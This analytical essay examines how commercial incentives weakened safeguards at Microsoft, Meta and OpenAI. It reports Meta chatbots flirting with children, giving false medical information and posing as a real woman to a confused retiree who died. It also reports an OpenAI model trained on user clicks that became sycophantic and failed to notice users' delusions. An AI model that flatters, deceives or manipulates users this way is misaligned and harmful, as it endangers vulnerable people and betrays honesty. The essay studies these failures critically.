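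The company also began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition service. Microsoft reported in 2025 that government agencies had to meet strict criteria to get access, and that customers might later have to confirm that their information was still correct. This kind of limit is harder to ignore than a written principle, because customers can't use the service without approval. It works well for a specialised product that Microsoft can withhold. The company had much more trouble with cloud storage, a general product that almost any organisation can buy.

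### Azure and the Israeli military

Israel's Ministry of Defense is a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out storage, computing power and AI services. In early 2025 the Associated Press and the Guardian reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology in the war in Gaza, and some employees began to protest. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to establish further facts. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents.

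On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Microsoft also disclosed that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it had given Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some of the government's requests and denying others.

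On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Sources in the unit told the reporters that the military had used the calls to plan airstrikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

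Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and acknowledged that its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records showing that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, but its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, would continue.

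According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Guardian's sources expected Unit 8200 to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could have used this as an excuse to keep the customer, but it disabled the services.

Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and lists five areas of change. The company is strengthening the review it carries out before signing contracts related to national security. It is also reconsidering how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and it will check periodically whether a customer's project has changed or events have made it riskier. The other two changes are clearer guidance for employees and a new channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they wish.

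Microsoft already had a pre-contract review for national security work, so the weakness lay in how it designed or applied that review. The summary doesn't give the criteria for refusing a contract under the improved review or identify who can refuse one. A month earlier, EFF, a digital rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Microsoft published its own five-page account, which gives little detail about what the investigators found.

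### Why the first review missed it

Smith explained that the Guardian had sources with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft does not read what its customers store, and neither it nor Covington looked at the ministry's content. Smith told employees that this privacy has "business value", because customers can rely on it. The promise that helps sales also prevents Microsoft from seeing whether customers are following their contracts. Abandoning it would be worse, since that would expose hospitals, newspapers and everyone else who stores data on Azure, so Microsoft needs other ways to notice abuse.

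Neither inquiry examined customer content, yet the second found supporting evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. At least some of that evidence must have existed in May. The limits that Microsoft acknowledged in May do not explain the first inquiry's failure either, because the data was on Azure and not on the ministry's own servers or another company's cloud. The difference in August was that a newspaper had told Microsoft which unit to look at and what that unit was storing.

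IHRB also points to Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, who had worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. Some apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. None of this came out in the first review, and IHRB argues that executives had to consider whether local staff had concealed what they knew. Microsoft has not said publicly that anyone misled it, but its decision to re-examine foreign security clearances fits the possibility that some employees knew things they could not, or would not, tell headquarters.

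The sensitive uses process was also poorly suited to catching this case. It covers AI systems, and a contract for ordinary storage doesn't obviously meet any of its triggers, whatever the customer plans to store. None of Microsoft's three public statements on the affair mentions a sensitive uses review. A review at the time of the sale also wouldn't have been enough if the unit's use of Azure grew or changed afterwards. In 2026, Microsoft promised periodic checks that are meant to catch such changes.

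Outsiders exposed the problem, and they had been questioning Microsoft's government business for years. In 2021, after requests from shareholders, the company promised an independent assessment of how its contracts with police, immigration authorities and other government bodies affected human rights (Fortune, 2021). On 1 July 2025, five weeks before the Guardian's article, 59 shareholders asked for a report on whether Microsoft's checks could detect customers who misused its technology. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, which supports their proposal, cites the later cut-off as a reason for the request. A 2026 shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice organisation, argues again that Microsoft's checks are inadequate, noting that the Guardian found the misuse after Microsoft's own procedures had missed it.

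The role of money in the failure is harder to establish. IHRB cites the Guardian's estimate that Microsoft provided Israeli intelligence units with engineering support worth $10 million during the war. That sum is trivial for a company with revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, but it could matter much more to a national sales office. The National (2026) reports that when the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, the company praised the office as one of the three fastest-growing in its group of comparable countries. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the departure followed an internal investigation into the office's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft had put the office under its French subsidiary. ArcaMax notes that neither the company nor the departing manager gave the investigation as the reason for the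 departure.

Commercial pressure was probably strongest on the people who managed the account, and headquarters relied on them for information. No public evidence shows that anyone in Microsoft's leadership knew about the surveillance and tolerated it for the revenue. Of the four forms of override, this case fits the one in which a rule goes unapplied, because Microsoft did not apply its ban on mass surveillance until it disabled the services in September 2025. Carelessness, secrecy and local sales targets could each explain why.

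Once it had the facts, Microsoft cut off a government customer within two months, which few large technology companies have done in wartime. That looks like restraint, but according to IHRB, the company was also alarmed to find that storing the calls on European servers exposed it to European law. It also disabled services for only one unit and kept the larger relationship, so the cost was probably modest.

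### What ethics staff have told researchers

Before the Azure case, researchers had interviewed people who do this work at technology companies, and their studies describe several of the same weaknesses. Three of the best known are Metcalf, Moss and boyd's *Owning Ethics* (2019), *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) by Rakova and colleagues, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) by Ali and colleagues. They predate most of the laws that now apply to AI companies and much of the review process that Microsoft describes in its recent reports.

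Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, many of whom found it hard to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Product teams often heard about an ethical problem when the design was nearly finished and changing it meant missing a deadline. Rakova and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people, found that companies mostly reacted to problems, often after bad publicity or pressure from customers, much as Microsoft did in the Azure case.

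Companies have improved on this in some respects. Microsoft now requires a review before it releases a generative AI product, and says it brings in its experts earlier than it used to. But safety teams still face the pressure to sign off early that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes.

The practitioners in the 2023 study also struggled with demands to quantify their concerns. Their companies set goals and rewarded staff by metrics such as user growth, and concerns that nobody could express as a metric tended to lose out. Ethics specialists can't count the harms they prevent, because those harms never happen. Companies therefore accept a forecast as evidence of a benefit but require data as evidence of a harm.

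Better measurement has since helped with some harms. When Microsoft tested a model that processes speech, the model guessed sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of the tests. Instructing the model not to do so cut the figure to 0.4%. A reviewer can cite a result like that instead of having to win an argument about values. But tests of this kind measure how a model behaves in a laboratory, and none would have revealed what an intelligence unit kept in its storage account. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft applied the same uneven standard when it concluded from a lack of evidence that it had kept its human rights commitments.

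Ethics staff need to know whom to ask and who will listen, and Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganisations broke those relationships and scattered what people had learned. In March 2023, for example, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, survived, but Microsoft lost people who knew the products well enough to apply them.

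This makes the work depend heavily on individuals. Ali and colleagues call their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade colleagues one at a time to take their concerns seriously, with little formal authority. Doing so could damage their careers, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Metcalf and colleagues report that the people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies worked with staff who believed that talented engineers could handle ethical problems themselves, that these problems had technical solutions, and that ethics had to be compatible with profit. One interviewee said staff would skip a process that felt like a roadblock because nobody made them follow it.

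Microsoft's formal network of Champs, set up in 2020, addresses part of this criticism. Champs have a recognised role, a reporting tool and a central office they can consult, and senior executives are accountable for each division's compliance. But Champs work inside the divisions whose products they help to assess, so they may favour their own side, as the auditors and advisers in the experiments did.

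These interview studies have small samples, and people who work on ethics may overestimate how often they were right and the product team was wrong. We cannot tell from them how many harmful products a stronger process would have stopped. But the Azure case fits their account of personal risk. The New Arab, carrying an Associated Press report, counted a dozen employees who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests. Microsoft's new anonymous reporting channel should make it safer to raise a concern, but it will be less useful to employees whose foreign security clearances forbid them to describe what they have seen.

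## Meta's written rules for what chatbots may say to children

Microsoft has publicly described how its harm reviews work but said little about what its reviewers accept or reject. More is known about the standards at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because an internal document leaked. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was more than 200 pages long. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI assistant and the chatbot characters on its apps. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

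### What the standards allowed

The standards gave examples of types of request, with possible responses marked acceptable or unacceptable. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, Meta's image generator could deflect the request by showing her with an enormous fish. The standards showed this picture next to the sort of image the user presumably wanted, which was labelled "unacceptable". The generator could also show someone punching or kicking an adult, even an elderly one, but not death or gore.

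Meta explained in the rules that an acceptable answer was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules marked the worst behaviour the company would tolerate.

Under Meta's standards, chatbots could talk to a child in romantic or sensual terms, act out romantic scenes and praise the child's looks, but they could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards covered these younger children even though Meta offered its chatbots only to people aged 13 and over. Senator Edward Markey pointed out this contradiction in a letter to Meta. He had already urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots.

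The rules also let a chatbot give false medical information, on the grounds that Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". They generally banned hate speech but allowed a chatbot to write, on request, a paragraph arguing that one race was less intelligent than another.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the standards, as did its chief ethicist. These approvers at least had access to the wording, whereas staff at Microsoft's headquarters may not have known what the company's customer was doing in the Azure case.

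One innocent explanation is that staff carried over habits from moderating users' posts, where a platform allows many things it wouldn't endorse. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that a company is in a different moral position when its own product generates the material than when users post it. She was puzzled that Meta had allowed some of it.

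### Meta's reply

After Reuters asked about them, Meta deleted the passages that let chatbots flirt or engage in romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

Meta kept the rules that allowed romantic role play with adults and false information, and it did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged. It also refused to release the new version, so outsiders cannot check what changed. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, Simon Willison (2025) called documents like Meta's rules some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems should behave, and wished AI companies were more open about such decisions.

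The rules that Meta kept did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting, and a death in New Jersey had already shown how much this could matter. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes how a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and become confused. The chatbot told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Four months after his death, the same chatbot was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter.

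The passages about children seem more likely to reflect a decision that Meta later found impossible to defend than an error. A reviewer can easily miss a bad example in a document of more than 200 pages, but there were several such examples, and someone had decided that the rules should be stricter for children under 13. Internal messages from early 2024 also describe staff working on romantic chatbots for users under 18. If so, this was an override by reinterpretation, because Meta kept its general ban on sexualising children while its working rules gave the ban a very narrow meaning.

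### What the evidence shows about motive

The passages Reuters quoted from the standards don't mention revenue or engagement (how often and how long people use a product). The best evidence about motive comes from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these documents, which became public in January 2026.

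In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that marketing romantic characters under 18 to adults was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become the main way teenagers used the chatbots, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that. He also predicted a public backlash, so his objection was partly commercial.

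The messages also describe the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, though he wrote none of them. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach as a matter of choice and "non-censorship". In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, and that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

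Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and some evidence supports him. In another message, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with characters under 18. Zuckerberg therefore seems to have accepted some limits while rejecting others that his safety staff wanted.

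Current and former employees who helped design and train the chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar account in April 2025, according to Futurism, but the Journal and Horwitz may have relied on some of the same people.

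Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to keep people using a chatbot is to exploit their desire for attention and approval. Social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so they have a reason to do this. Lee left Meta shortly before it dissolved the division in late 2023, and the key decisions in the court documents date from 2024, so her remarks are better evidence about the industry's incentives than about why Meta made these choices.

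Judging only by the documents, Zuckerberg may simply have believed that adults should be free to talk about sex with a chatbot. That would explain looser rules for adults, but not why he would refuse to let parents turn the chatbots off, since those controls would have given families more choice. A wish for more teenagers to use the product explains the refusal better, though the messages don't record his reasons and he may have had others, such as the time needed to build the controls.

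In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions entirely until it could build a new version. Meta accepted less use of its product, but by then it faced a jury, an angry Congress and the publication of its emails, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done without these pressures.

### Scam advertisements and the price of enforcement

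Meta's staff wrote much more plainly about how they weighed harm against revenue in the company's advertising business. In November 2025 Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, based on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions produced between 2021 and 2025. The investigation was part of the work that won Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham a Pulitzer Prize, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

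The best-known figure is Meta's projection that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The projection included illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, though people often describe all of it as scam revenue. Which?, a British consumer organisation, gives the exact estimate as 10.1%. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters that Meta had later arrived at a lower number because the original counted many legitimate advertisements. He would not disclose the new number.

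According to a narrower estimate in a November 2024 document, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claimed to come from a well-known brand or public figure. That is $7 billion a year, or more than 4% of revenue. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, which is less than two months of this income.

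Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reports that Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold more for ads. The higher price probably deterred some of them, but Meta also earned more from each ad the others bought.

The 95% threshold for banning advertisers minimises harm only if banning an honest business does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraud continue at the higher price. If *p* is the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, *F* is the harm of letting a fraud continue, and *H* is the harm of banning an honest business, a ban reduces expected harm when *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. When *p* is 95%, the two sides are equal if *H* is 19 times *F*. Wrongful bans do serious damage to small businesses that find their customers on Facebook, so a fairly high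 threshold is reasonable. But one fraudulent advertiser can cheat many people, which makes a ratio of 19 to 1 hard to defend unless the company also counts its own lost revenue.

Meta also limited how much revenue enforcement could cost. Reuters, quoted in Platformer, found that in the first half of 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers "wasn't allowed" to take actions costing more than 0.15% of total revenue. Fortune (2025) puts this at about $135 million. That figure is plausible, since it implies half-year revenue of $90 billion, and Meta took in $201 billion in all of 2025. The limit is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the riskier scam advertisements. If the limit was binding, the team could have removed only a small part of those advertisements.

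Meta disputes that the 0.15% figure was a strict cap and describes it as a forecast, according to Brandon Himpfen's blog summary of the reporting. If so, Meta had estimated what enforcement would cost but had not forbidden the team to exceed that estimate. Checking this would require the full document, which Meta has not published.

Stone's general objection was that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Some of the documents support him, because they set a goal of cutting scam advertisements by as much as half in certain markets. But in others, staff worried that reducing revenue from these advertisements too abruptly would disrupt Meta's business projections. Meta seems to have wanted to reduce scams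 only as quickly as its budget allowed.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the chatbot documents that commercial incentives overrode Meta's commitments. Meta's rules banned these advertisements, and staff discussed the lost revenue as a reason to enforce those rules slowly. This makes it harder to assume that Meta sets its safeguards without regard to what they cost, though it doesn't prove that Meta made the same calculation about chatbots, which other people managed and which brought in far less money.

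### Software in place of reviewers

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported in May that software would soon handle up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments for new products. Until then, people had done almost all of this work, which included checking whether a new feature could harm minors. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. According to TipRanks's summary of the report, Meta's internal documents listed AI safety and risks to young people among the areas the company might automate.

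Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". This fits the 90% figure if most product changes are minor. But someone has to decide which changes are low-risk, and the software relies on answers from a team that wants to launch its product. Microsoft's questionnaire for generative AI products has the same weakness.

NPR connected the change to a wider push at Meta for faster updates and fewer restrictions on speech. A former executive warned that the change would create higher risks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. Meta has some legal reason to be careful, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required it to review the privacy of product updates since 2012. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy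 programme.

Automation could improve some reviews, because software can check every small change in the same way and leave experts more time for difficult cases. Human reviewers can also judge badly, as people in several departments did when they approved the chatbot standards. But an employee can refuse to sign or can write an email like Sinha's, which a court can later read. If software approves a feature without anyone examining it, there may be no record of an objection.

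### What the courts decided

None of Meta's large court cases in 2026 was mainly about chatbots. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023, before Meta released the companions that its safety staff objected to. The state alleged that Meta had misled the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram and that their design exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

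The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two phases of the case. A jury heard the consumer protection claims between 2 February and 24 March. PPC Land reports that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In May a judge heard the separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge ruled for the state in August, finding that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and made child sexual exploitation easier.

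The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million to repair the damage, mostly for treatment, bringing the total to $942 million. He also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots. According to PBS News, these and the other safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

New Mexico won a much larger sum in a different case, about what Meta had told Facebook users. A jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, a record for the company according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). The penalty equals about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it is far harder to treat as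 a routine business expense than the $1 billion Meta had expected to pay over scam advertisements.

In the largest case about children, dozens of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, hiding the harm and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes their claim that Meta's "motive is profit", which the company disputed. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety, but the two sides settled eight days into the trial, before the jury ruled on that claim. The settlement also meant that Zuckerberg did not have to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

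Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with the states (Georgia Attorney General's Office, *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). Spread over ten years, the payments come to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The changes to its products may cost it more, because they reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. The list doesn't mention chatbots, and the agreement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

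If other social media platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its overnight block grows from six hours to nine. Meta has a commercial reason to want these conditions, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open another app. The states have a reason to accept them too, because a strict limit on one company's apps protects children less if they move to a competitor's.

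## OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o, then the default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Meta's staff put in writing how much revenue their enforcement could cost, but no comparable document has come to light about this update, and the people who approved it may all have wanted a safe product.

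### How the update passed review

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training and review in more detail.

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

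An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the older signals and 0.4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as clicks carry less than a third of the weight. If clicks carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.58. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and the honest answer still scores higher on the older signals.

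The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that people who tried this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test tracks but doesn't mention this result.

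OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

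OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model's absurd praise. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

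The restored version, from late March, was milder but still too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### A number on one side only

A review can fail in this way even if nobody intends to trade safety for growth. OpenAI's review had a number for the benefit but not for the concern, an imbalance that ethics staff at other companies had already described to researchers.

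But OpenAI had some control over what it measured. It hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, but two years later it still had no launch test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but had not made their work part of the launch process.

The innocent explanation is also less convincing for the training than for the launch. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which answers they preferred. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them because the model was so successful, and one person who worked on it called the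 increase in daily users a "wow" bump.

An A/B test is also much better at detecting a common preference than a rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people try each version of a model, and 52% of those who try the new one prefer it. That result is four standard deviations from an even split, so it is very unlikely to be luck. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in each group. If the new version raised that rate by half, there would be three or four extra cases, a difference that chance often produces. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, the same increase would affect 175,000. OpenAI has not published the size of its test, and nobody knows whether the update had such an effect, but a test with 10,000 people per version could easily have missed it.

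OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some users, and public notice of even subtle updates. The first promise is the most important because it allows OpenAI to stop a launch over a concern it has not quantified. However, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. OpenAI later cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is willing to stop at least some launches.

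By October 2025, OpenAI had created tests for emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an update that month led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests, but researchers at Stanford and MIT also found its newer model, GPT-5, safer than GPT-4o.

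Commercial pressure grew at the same time. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it now limits the weight of this feedback and balances it against expert review. That may well work, but OpenAI had good reason to worry about growth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that the company failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and then missed several monthly sales targets.

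### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, records that a day after the launch, Altman promised to restore the old model for paying customers. A few days later he added that if OpenAI ever did retire it, "we will give plenty of notice". OpenAI had acknowledged the week before the launch that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company therefore brought back a model it knew could be bad for vulnerable people, and made it a paid feature.

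On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* noted that Altman had promised plenty of notice. Fifteen days is hard to call plenty, and #keep4o (2026), a users' campaign, accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust".

OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT because newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI left this reason out of its public announcement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also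 kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, which is easier to explain by low demand than by danger.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users recreating the model through the developers' service. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Such accounts gave OpenAI both an ethical and a commercial reason to keep the model, so its reversal in August did not necessarily put revenue ahead of ethics. The final retirement is weak evidence of restraint, because the company had little to lose by then.

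### Lawsuits over harm to users

For a long time, ChatGPT's website carried only a small warning that it "can make mistakes". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI has since added parental alerts and prompts to take a break, which it presents as support for people in distress.

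Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Families accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI calls the cases heartbreaking but says it is unclear how far AI causes such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. HH was in use for less than a week, so most of the alleged harm probably involves other versions of the model. The lawsuits could still provide better evidence of OpenAI's motives than either of its own accounts if they reveal what the people who approved those versions knew, as New Mexico's lawsuit did for Meta's chatbots.

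### Advertising and adult content

Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he regarded advertising as a last resort. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The company says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information reports in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* that the number of advertisers then rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October.

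OpenAI did not break a promise by introducing advertising, since it had called advertising a last resort and had not ruled it out. Its explanation is also plausible, because many users can't or won't pay. But advertising gives the company a stronger reason to want heavy users. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT for hours uses computing power without bringing in extra money, whereas a free user who does the same can now see more advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes how a language model infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation so that the system can choose an advertisement. When OpenAI and MIT studied nearly a thousand people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or troubled people use ChatGPT more.

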